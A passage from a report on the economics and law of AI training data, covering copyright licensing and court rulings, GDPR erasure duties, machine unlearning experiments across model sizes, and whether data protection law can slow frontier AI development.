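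The settlement amount mainly reflects US damages law, which sets a usual minimum of $750 and a maximum of $150,000 per work. For all the works in the settlement, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion. Such damages depend on how many works a developer copied, regardless of the model's size.

### Paying for every word

The deals and the settlement cover only a small part of the text that frontier models learn from. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write all of that text from scratch. They assumed people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about $2.1 billion per trillion words.

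At this rate, the text for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. It would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. For eight of ten recent developers, the text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three of them, more than a full year's revenue.

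The same method gives an even higher cost for a current frontier model. A compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 41 trillion tokens, or roughly 31 trillion words. Writing them would cost about $65 billion, over 90 times the $700 million estimated for compute.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method values a novel at $150, about a twentieth of what Anthropic paid per book, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although producing its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. But market prices could be lower still, because the text already exists, usually written for other reasons, and many writers might accept much less than the cost of writing it again. Kandpal and Raffel present the figure as what developers owe for people's work, which is a moral claim more than a forecast.

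It is also unclear from the estimate whether the data bill grows faster than the compute bill. Kandpal and Raffel cite figures showing that datasets double in size every eight months and training costs double every nine, which would make data a slowly growing share of the total. Newer growth rates suggest the opposite. If compute grows fivefold a year, a compute-optimal run needs about 2.2 times as much text each year, while training costs rise 3.5-fold. At a fixed price per word, the data bill would then shrink by about a third each year relative to the cost of training.

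### Flat fees and royalties

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run and earns $5 billion a year, and both figures grow 3.5-fold annually. The table compares three licences that each cost $100 million at the start: a flat fee, a fixed price per token and a 2% royalty on revenue. Percentages in the table are shares of the training cost.

| Year | Training cost | Flat fee | Price per token | Royalty |
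|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million (10%) | $100 million (10%) | $100 million (10%) |
| 1 | $3.5 billion | $100 million (2.9%) | $224 million (6.4%) | $350 million (10%) |
| 2 | $12.3 billion | $100 million (0.8%) | $500 million (4.1%) | $1.2 billion (10%) |
| 3 | $42.9 billion | $100 million (0.2%) | $1.1 billion (2.6%) | $4.3 billion (10%) |

The royalty stays at a tenth of the training cost only because revenue grows as fast as that cost. If revenue instead doubled each year, the royalty would fall to about 2% of the training cost by year three.

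A flat licence fee becomes trivial only for developers whose training budgets keep growing. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 15-fold in a year, a company that reproduces the $1 billion model a year later spends about $67 million on training. The same $100 million fee would then more than double its total cost.

The market seems to be moving away from flat fees. Everything-PR describes a shift towards payment by use, in which publishers earn more when AI products retrieve their articles more often. For example, the start-up ProRata shares half its revenue with publishers. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a scheme that takes into account how much of a publisher's content a product uses and whether it credits the publisher.

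Payment by use is harder to apply to training than to retrieval. The operator of a chatbot can count how often it retrieves an article, but Kandpal and Raffel point out that measuring exactly how much one text contributed to a model would require retraining the model without that text. They suggest paying authors a royalty instead of an upfront fee, because a royalty costs a developer little until its model earns money. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the royalty among millions of authors.

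### Whether developers have to pay

In the United States, whether developers must pay for licences depends on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. One dispute is whether losing a possible licence fee for training counts as harm. Counting it is partly circular, because the owner loses a fee only if the law requires developers to pay one.

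In June 2025, two federal judges in California rejected lost licence fees as a harm that counts against fair use. One of them, Judge Alsup, ruled in the Anthropic case that training on books was fair use. The Authors Guild quotes his view that a market for training licences "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit" and objects that such a market already exists. According to White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*, he also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. He did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies, and the company later settled.

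On this reasoning, a developer can lawfully train on a book for no more than the price of a lawful copy. At $20 a copy, buying all the works in the settlement would have cost about $10 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay.

Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later, but on narrower grounds. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025), he also rejected the claim about lost training fees but found another argument "far more promising": that a model could produce enough competing works to reduce sales of the originals. The authors who sued had offered too little evidence of this, so others with better evidence could still win.

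A third case went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a rival search tool. The trial court counted harm to a potential market for training data against ROSS, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the result in September 2026. This was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

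The appeal ruling may have little effect on language models. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), stresses that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose. ROSS's tool also returned passages from existing court decisions rather than generating new text. But *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, argues that developers of generative models have reason for concern.

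Two European courts, both ruling at first instance, disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. It held that a memorised text is a copy inside the model and that the EU's exception for text and data mining does not cover it. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model does not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

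If other courts follow the Munich court, the need for a licence will depend partly on how much a model memorises. Larger models tend to memorise more, so their developers might have to license a larger share of the same text unless they prevent memorisation during training, as the Apertus developers tried to do.

In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they can lawfully access, with no opt-out for its owner. Developers would pay a royalty, set as a fixed percentage of their global revenue, once they sell a product, according to the European Commission (2025). Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) adds that a central body would collect the money and that rights holders would have to register their works to be paid.

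This proposal has stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had still not produced its second paper, due in February. In July, the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using a news agency's articles while their case continues. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* quotes the court's view that needing licences from many sources would make developing a language model "economically unviable". The court's provisional view was that OpenAI's training did not infringe copyright.

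### What a market price would be

Rights holders argue that existing deals prove that a market exists and that developers can afford to pay much more. Nine US newspapers are seeking more than $10 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, which they call "a pittance" in their lawsuit beside what AI companies earn from copyrighted work, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In a case about chatbot answers, the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun wants about £83 for each of 119,467 articles. Judge Chhabria doubted that having to pay would stop AI development. If the works are as necessary as companies say, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders", according to IPWatchdog's *Judge Says Authors Made the Wrong Arguments in Ruling for Meta* (2025).

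Developers and their defenders reply that a model learns from text much as a person does. Kandpal and Raffel, who disagree, illustrate the argument with an engineer who reads a blog post about programming, does better work and earns a raise. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share. A more practical objection is that reaching so many owners is expensive. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) cites evidence that the cost and logistics of a licensing market could be prohibitive.

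The Anthropic settlement reserves $18.2 million for administration, or about $41 per claimed work. That is small beside the $3,000 for a book, but ten times the $4 at which Kandpal and Raffel value a 2,000-word blog post. Paying every web page's author individually would probably cost more in administration than the authors would receive.

The compute multiplier suggests an upper limit on what a developer would pay for a licence. If a $700 million run needed 1% more compute to reach the same loss without a publisher's archive, the archive would be worth about $7 million. With the same multiplier, it would be worth about $70 million to a $7 billion run. A fee that is fixed during a contract could therefore rise at renewal as training budgets grow, especially if other text becomes scarce.

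For now, most publishers have little bargaining power over training data. Fan and colleagues left more than a thousand news publishers out of a small model's training data, and it did about as well, so a developer can probably do without any one of them. Removing all of their text, along with books and most of the web, would harm a model far more. Rights holders who negotiate together can therefore ask for much more than the combined total they could get separately. A compulsory royalty would give them some of that power without requiring them to agree among themselves.

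## Whether erasure gets harder in larger models

A developer can buy a licence before training, but most erasure requests arrive after the text has shaped the model. Retraining without the text removes its influence completely but costs about as much as the original run, so it gets more expensive as models grow. Editing the finished model costs very little, even for large models, but can leave personal data behind. Small experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger models retain more of it after editing.

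### When the duty applies to a model

Article 17 of the GDPR covers a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that national authorities should judge each claim of anonymity separately. According to slides from the EDPB (2025), a model can count as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data by querying it.

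Larger models tend to memorise more of the same text, so a small model might pass this test where a large one fails. Only the large model's developer would then have to erase anything from the model.

Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because its parameters encode statistical relationships between fragments of words, not records about people. On this view, people can still demand erasure from the training dataset and object to what a chatbot tells its users, but their rights don't extend to the model itself. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that some models reproduce real email addresses from their training data. The EDPB's opinion also carries more weight because the board represents all the EU's national authorities.

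Velli (2024) notes that people can also request erasure if the training was unlawful. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* adds that authorities can impose fines, temporary limits or erasure of the unlawfully processed data. If the developer makes the model anonymous afterwards, the original breach should not affect the lawfulness of using it. A reliable way to remove personal data could therefore let the developer keep using the whole model.

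US regulators have gone further and ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". It describes the remedy as an extreme response to one person's request under Article 17, because the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people or more. A company loses more from such an order when the model cost more to train.

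### Retraining from scratch

Retraining is the simplest form of exact unlearning. Even if every request qualified for the GDPR's longest deadline, three months, a developer that retrained to meet it would pay for four full runs a year. That would come to $4 million a year for a model that cost $1 million to train, and $2.8 billion a year for the largest known training run, estimated earlier at $700 million. The cost relative to the original run is the same in both cases.

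When someone asks a developer to erase their records, the developer can leave them out of the next model's training data. This costs almost nothing extra, because developers replace their models regularly anyway, and it works equally well for models of any size. However, the person has to wait for the new model, perhaps well past the legal deadline, and the developer has to withdraw the old one.

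Retraining also removes only what the developer can find. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody organises training data by the person it concerns, and that the tools for searching it make mistakes. The scope of a request can also be unclear. A request to remove someone's photographs might cover only portraits, or also family pictures and street scenes with the person in the background. Text that mentions someone in passing raises the same problem.

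### Retraining only part of the model

Sharded training, known as SISA, reduces retraining. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. The developer also saves checkpoints, copies of a model at intermediate stages of training. When someone asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained that person's data.

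With 20 equal shards, deleting one record means retraining 5% of the system. But if 100 records to be deleted are scattered at random, each shard has a 1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994 chance of containing at least one of them, so the developer has to retrain about 99% of the system.

More shards help, but each model learns from less text. With 20 shards, each model has a twentieth of the data, which roughly triples the error due to limited text, according to the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula. With 1,000 shards, that error is about 12 times what it would be for a single model trained on all the data. Combining the models' predictions offsets some of the increase, but the developer has to run every model for every answer.

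*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers mainly use sharding when they train an existing base model further, not in pretraining. Storing many copies of a large model is expensive, so some versions keep the base model fixed and train only small added components for each shard. This approach suits a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records. It does not help erase personal data from the base model, and a developer cannot apply it to a model already trained without sharding.

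A developer can also keep one model and repeat only the later part of its training. Abdullah (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, tested a system that does this. During training, the system saves checkpoints and records the examples in each small batch, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete an example, it returns to the last checkpoint before that example first appeared and repeats the training from there, with a blank in the example's place.

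The method was exact for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. All 2,775,208,960 stored values matched those of a separate run that had also blanked out the deleted examples. The log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But deleting a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the 3,183 seconds of the original training. These were short runs of further training on a single chip. Nobody has shown that the match would stay exact in pretraining on thousands of chips, where small differences in the order of calculations can change the result.

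The time saved depends on where the deleted examples fall. In a smaller model, deleting examples that all came late in training meant repeating only 41% of the steps. If m examples are scattered at random, the developer has to repeat an average share of about

m / (m + 1)

of the run, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. The table compares this with sharding, ignoring the savings from checkpoints within each shard.

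| Records deleted | Retrained with 20 shards | Retrained with 1,000 shards | Repeated with a log and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 99.9% |

One person's request can involve many records. A single request from someone mentioned on 20 web pages would be enough to reach the case in the second row, and a frontier developer could receive thousands of requests. Larger training datasets probably contain more pages about each person, so these shortcuts save less as models grow.

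Storage is a smaller problem. Abdullah's experiment used 4 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a checkpoint of a model with 2 trillion parameters, the compute-optimal size for the largest known run, would take 8 terabytes. Storing 1,000 such checkpoints at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $2 million a year. However, a deleted record influences every checkpoint saved after it appeared in training, so the developer would have to replace those too.

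### Editing the finished model

Gradient ascent, the simplest method of approximate unlearning, reverses ordinary training so that each update makes the target passage less likely. The method has no built-in stopping point, so it can ruin the rest of the model if it runs too long.

Preference-based methods treat the unwanted passage as an example of a bad answer. In negative preference optimisation (NPO), the strength of each update relative to gradient ascent is

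2 / (1 + (p₀/p)^β)

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave the passage, p is its current probability and β is a constant the developer chooses. The strength starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the passage has become ten times less likely, so the updates fade as they succeed. SimNPO, a later version, adjusts for the length of the passage and doesn't need the original model for comparison. Developers usually also train on text they want to keep, to limit the damage.

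*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compares these methods with a new one, MASC. MASC lowers the probability of each unwanted token only until it is no longer clearly higher than the probabilities of the most likely alternatives, and stops once enough tokens meet that condition. One test used the methods to make a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters forget a set of BBC news articles. The scores run from 0 to 100.

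| Model | Word-for-word recall of deleted articles | Questions about deleted articles | Questions about kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO, with training on kept text | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 | 45.8 | 37.0 |
| MASC | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 |

None of the methods matched retraining. Gradient ascent destroyed the model's knowledge of both the kept and the deleted articles. NPO and SimNPO left much of the deleted knowledge in place, and MASC removed it but also cut the score on the kept articles by more than half. Even the retrained model answered some questions about the deleted articles, probably by guessing or because the same facts appeared elsewhere in its training data.

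Excluding gradient ascent, each erasure run in this test took between 2 and 68 minutes on one chip, which costs less than $3 at $2 an hour. Larger models need more compute per update, but they also need more to train, so erasure still costs a tiny share of the original training run.

Deleted text can also return when a finished model is compressed, which developers often do by storing each parameter in fewer bits. In a test with the Harry Potter books, SimNPO reduced the score for word-for-word recall from 99.7 to 0, but compression to 4 bits per parameter raised it to 71. MASC's score stayed below 1. SimNPO had evidently left the text in the model, and anyone with a copy of the model could recover it with a routine procedure. A developer would find it hard to argue that extraction from such a model is "very unlikely".

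Di Gennaro and colleagues also tested whether unlearned models could be statistically distinguished from a retrained one, using TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. A perfect match would score 1. MASC scored about 3 × 10^−7 and SimNPO about 5 × 10^−24. The researchers warn that current approximate methods do not offer dependable privacy guarantees.

### Two studies of model size

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found that unlearning suppresses facts more effectively in larger models but leaves more of them in the model. They trained four models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies listing details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. They also trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught the models to answer questions about the other half with a score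 of around 80%.

The researchers then trained the models to fail questions about one detail, such as a person's employer. Afterwards they tested the same facts by having the models complete a biography from its beginning. The smallest model's score on the targeted questions fell below 20%, but it could still complete many of the biographies. It retained about 20 points more accuracy for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often.

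With both gradient ascent and SimNPO, larger models did worse on the targeted questions but retained more of the same facts in biographies. A third method taught the smallest model to reply "I don't know" but barely affected its score on the biographies, which never fell below 98%.

Krishnan and colleagues measured these scores relative to each model's starting level, so the trend does not simply reflect larger models starting with more knowledge. But the training settings may explain part of it. For the two larger models, the researchers used a learning rate 40% as high, which made the updates smaller, and gave more weight to preserving other knowledge. Both choices could have protected the biographies.

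Di Gennaro and colleagues used much larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the TOFU questions and answers, then trained it to unlearn a tenth of them. Before unlearning, larger models had memorised more. The overlap between their answers and the correct ones grew as model size to the power 0.27 for the original questions and 0.11 for reworded ones. After unlearning, this difference had largely disappeared. The table gives values from the curves the researchers fitted to the results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

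| Method | Measure | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Overlap with deleted answers, original questions | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SimNPO | Overlap with deleted answers, reworded questions | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | Performance on kept material | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| MASC | Overlap with deleted answers, original questions | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| MASC | Overlap with deleted answers, reworded questions | 0.32 | 0.29 |
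| MASC | Performance on kept material | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained without the deleted answers also had an overlap of 0.40, because a plausible wrong answer shares many words with the right one. An overlap of about 0.4 therefore does not mean that a model remembers 40% of the answers. On these questions, the largest models behaved much as if they had never learned the facts.

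Larger models scored higher on kept material after unlearning, but they tend to do better on such tests before any unlearning, so the higher scores don't show that unlearning damaged them less. The study has stronger evidence that leftover memorisation stays flat as models grow, though this comes from only four model sizes, and the scores rose and fell between them.

### Whether the two studies conflict

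Both findings can be true because the studies tested different things. Di Gennaro and colleagues deleted answers to questions and then asked the same questions, sometimes reworded. Krishnan and colleagues also suppressed answers to questions, but found the surviving facts by asking for a biography. A larger model could easily stop answering every version of a question and still produce the fact in another kind of text. The studies also used models in different size ranges, so the trend at 210 million parameters might not continue to 7 billion. Settling the matter would require running the biography test on the larger models.

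Experiments with models that process both images and text offer some support for this explanation. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) compares versions of LLaVA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. After unlearning, both revealed 42% of the targeted details when asked directly. Through two other routes to the person's identity, however, the larger model had more leftover information than the smaller one, at 22% compared with 12% for one route and 31% compared with 13% for the other.

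Qwen3-VL, another model family in the same study, showed a different pattern. The version with 8 billion parameters forgot the most but kept only 64% of what it was supposed to retain. The 4-billion version kept 94% but forgot less. The study concludes that size changes the balance between forgetting and retention, but not in a consistent direction. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), which also compares the two LLaVA sizes, reports that making the larger one forget a person was harder, and that it better preserved its general abilities.

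*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) rewarded models for answers that didn't mention any of about 50 terms associated with a famous person. Among three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the larger ones revealed more after unlearning. The larger models may have known more about these people to begin with, so this is weak evidence that unlearning itself became harder. The method also had a modest effect in the main experiment, on a model with 3.8 billion parameters, reducing the score on questions about the targets from 52% to 42%.

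How hard a fact is to erase may depend as much on the fact as on the model's size. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average success of unlearning fell by 14 points when harder examples replaced the standard TOFU deletion set, with the same methods and settings. Krishnan and colleagues found that real facts were harder to remove from OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, when they were common in its training data. Erasure is therefore easier for most private individuals, who appear on few pages, than for people whose details have spread widely.

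The number of requests matters too. In the image-and-text experiments, a larger deletion request left more information behind in 16 of 20 comparisons. A popular model's developer would probably receive more requests than a small competitor, so it could face a harder task even if model size itself had no effect.

None of this evidence comes from frontier models. According to Qiu and colleagues, most unlearning experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The compute-optimal model for the largest known training run would have about 200 times that number. The experiments also usually delete a few hundred examples chosen in advance, often invented facts that the model has only just learned. Removing facts about a real person from a frontier model means finding what it may have learned from many pages, in several languages, early in pretraining.

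### Blocking the output instead

Developers can leave the data in the model and use an output filter to keep it from reaching users. The filter checks each answer and blocks or rewrites any that contain certain information. Its cost depends on the length of the answers and the number of people whose information it blocks, not on the size of the model, so its relative cost falls as models grow.

A filter probably doesn't satisfy the law. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on the parameters, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They argue that suppression probably won't be enough if a law requires removal. Most of what researchers call unlearning in language models is also suppression by this definition, since it doesn't guarantee that the data has stopped influencing the model. A filter doesn't change the parameters,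 so it can help meet the EDPB's condition about queries but not the one about direct extraction. It also offers no protection once anyone can download the parameters.

In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice set a precedent for accepting suppression when it ruled on how far Google had to go to remove search results at a person's request. Google had to hide the links on the versions of its search engine for EU countries and at least "seriously discourage" people there from finding them by other means, but it did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues expect a court to apply a similar test of reasonable effort to AI output, based on how difficult the suppressed information is to extract. The comparison favours developers, perhaps too much, because a search engine links to pages that other people publish, while a language model can produce the information itself.

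Removing a person's data would not fully protect them either, because a model can still guess. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a model public details about a person and asks about that person's health. The model may infer the answer from what it learned about similar people, even after the developer has removed every record about that person and retrained. Larger models are generally better at such guesses, as the email experiments showed, so exact unlearning may protect people less as models improve. A developer that wants to prevent these answers still needs a filter after retraining.

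To filter out information about a person, the developer has to keep a record of what to block, which means storing data about someone who asked for erasure. A filter for a common name can also block harmless answers about other people who share it, while a narrow filter misses descriptions that identify the person without naming them.

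## What this implies for using data protection law to influence frontier development

Data protection law exists to protect people whose data companies use, but it also gives European regulators some influence over how developers train frontier models. Some researchers want governments to use data rules deliberately to influence that training. Whether this could work depends on how compliance costs change as models scale, how well regulators enforce the rules, and how easily developers can avoid them.

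### Which training runs a rule would slow

A rule slows the largest training runs most if its compute multiplier rises with scale, but if the multiplier falls, the rule mainly slows smaller runs and has almost no effect on frontier runs.

The table applies three cost patterns to two training runs. The smaller run takes about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2 million at the price assumed earlier for the largest known run. The larger run takes 100 times as much compute. The figures show how many times as much the developer has to spend to get an equally good model.

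| What the rule costs | $2 million run | $190 million run |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed compliance bill of $1 million | 1.5 | 1.005 |
| A loss gap that is always 4% of the reducible loss | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| A loss gap that is always 0.02 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The factor of 4.4 corresponds to the eleven-month delay calculated earlier, while a factor of 1.005 delays a developer by about a day. Paperwork, filtering and flat licence fees have effects similar to those in the first row. A minimisation duty that caps the amount of text, or a requirement to pretrain privately, could have effects as severe as those in the last row, or worse. No regulator is known to have imposed either on a frontier developer.

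None of these patterns is specific to dangerous capabilities, because data protection law applies only to data about identifiable people. The law would not limit a model of any size trained on viral protein sequences, which identify nobody. A small model that a hospital fine-tunes on patients' letters is fully covered, though few people would consider it a security risk. A rule that slowed all large training runs might delay dangerous capabilities that come mainly from scale, but it would delay useful ones just as much.

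### Why some people want to use it anyway

The case for data protection law is mostly practical. A new AI law takes years to negotiate, while the GDPR has applied since 2018. Every EU country has an authority that can demand information, ban processing and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and it applies while a developer is collecting data, before there is a finished model to test.

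*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues more generally for regulating data. It rejects the idea that the largest models are the main source of risk, and argues that rules about data would last longer than rules based on measures of model capability, which are hard to predict. It adds that existing rules on sensitive data could then apply to AI.

### What regulators have done so far

Supporters can also point to cases in which a regulator changed what a developer released or trained on. The best-known case began in Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. A data breach on 20 March had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after adding an age check,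 fuller privacy information and a way to object to training. It did not have to retrain the model.

In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The fine was about 2% of the estimated compute cost of the largest known training run.

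OpenAI never even had to pay the €15 million fine. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction, so it left open whether the training was lawful. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, and under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule the authority in the country of a company's main EU base takes the lead, as Rijo explains in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*. PPC Land describes the fine as the only one imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI product.

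Most large American AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission supervises most of the relevant developers. It has relied mainly on requests and negotiation. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe at the regulator's request. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, and it began on 27 May with clearer notices and an easier objection form. A few days earlier, a German appeal court in Cologne had refused to stop the training, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

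The Commission was more forceful with X, which used its users' posts to train the Grok models. The Commission went to the Irish High Court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. X made the commitment permanent in September. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

Another dispute arose in November 2026 over information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), the Commission called training on this information a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice.

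Large fines are a weaker threat than they appear. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on companies of all kinds, of which they have paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent. A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal for years.

These cases show that regulators can win users better information and a real chance to object, which is what the law is for. They offer little evidence that regulators can slow frontier development. Meta's pause lasted eleven months, but Meta released Llama 3.1, then its largest model, in July 2024, weeks after the pause began. X gave up less than three months of posts. None of these actions is known to have removed a web crawl from a frontier model's training data.

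### Proposals aimed at dangerous data

A government that wanted to use data to influence frontier models could write rules for that purpose. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, survey 15 possible mechanisms and concentrate on five:

- Data producers plant "canary tokens", unique strings that a model is very unlikely to produce unless it trained on the dataset containing them.
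- Developers filter harmful material out of their pretraining and fine-tuning data.
- Developers and data vendors report what their datasets contain.
- Both protect their datasets, and the software that generates data, against theft.
- Data vendors check who their customers are.

Filtering has the best experimental support of the five, because Rathi and Radford's filter removed most medical knowledge with little harm elsewhere. Data protection law does almost the opposite, because it can require a developer to remove the authors' names from a virology paper but doesn't restrict the paper's scientific content.

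Existing law requires only part of the proposed reporting. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary listing the main internet domains they scraped, but this list would rarely reveal whether a dataset includes instructions for a dangerous experiment.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data is hard to control because many people can use the same dataset at once, copying it costs almost nothing, and models can increasingly generate substitutes. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) accepts these difficulties but suggests that regulators could control the use of data in large training runs, because those runs need computing hardware that regulators can detect and count. It proposes that governments decide what data developers may accumulate and for what purposes, which would extend something like the GDPR's purpose rule from personal data to all training data.

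This solution works least well for small training runs, which are the hardest to find by looking for computing hardware. Yet the paper itself argues that size thresholds miss some risks, because even relatively small models can match larger ones if they train on sufficiently specific data.

### How developers can avoid the cost

A developer that faces limits on personal data can train on more data of other kinds. Program code contains few personal details beyond programmers' names and contact addresses, and models can write large numbers of exercises that aren't about real people.

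Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for human text. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check rewards correct answers. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that this method raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%. The rewards came from checking answers and program output, so this stage needed little information about real people.

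Shifting compute to such methods dilutes the effect of a data rule. If pretraining takes a share s of total compute and the rule multiplies only the pretraining cost by m, the overall multiplier is

s × m + (1 − s)

With m = 4.4, the overall multiplier is 2.7 if pretraining takes half the compute and 1.7 if it takes a fifth. At fivefold annual growth, the delay falls from eleven months to about seven in the first case and four in the second. The developer still needs extra compute to bring the base model up to the same standard, but that compute becomes a smaller part of the total.

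No experiment seems to have measured how much recent capability gains depended on personal data. Indirect evidence suggests that gains in mathematics and programming depended on it very little. The mathematical ability of the MixtureVitae models came mainly from exercises, not web text, and replacing identifiers did little harm to performance in most of the *KLUE* tests.

The base models, however, learned language and general knowledge from web pages. A rule that removed a large share of those pages from their training data would probably also harm the reinforcement learning that comes later. Gains in conversation and personal assistance probably depended more on personal data, since developers often fine-tune on real people's requests and ratings.

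The capabilities that worry security experts most, such as finding flaws in software or helping design pathogens, draw mainly on code and scientific writing. A limit on personal data is therefore likely to affect them less than it affects a chatbot's knowledge of people and everyday life.

Developers can also delay a product in Europe without changing how they train it. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023, after the Irish regulator asked for more information about privacy. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU its first Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Development continued while Europeans waited. The threat of losing European customers still gives regulators some bargaining power, and it helps explain why companies agreed to provide notices and objection forms.

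The easiest course for developers is to keep using personal data and rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis. EU legislators are considering whether to write this basis for AI training into the GDPR.

### The Digital Omnibus

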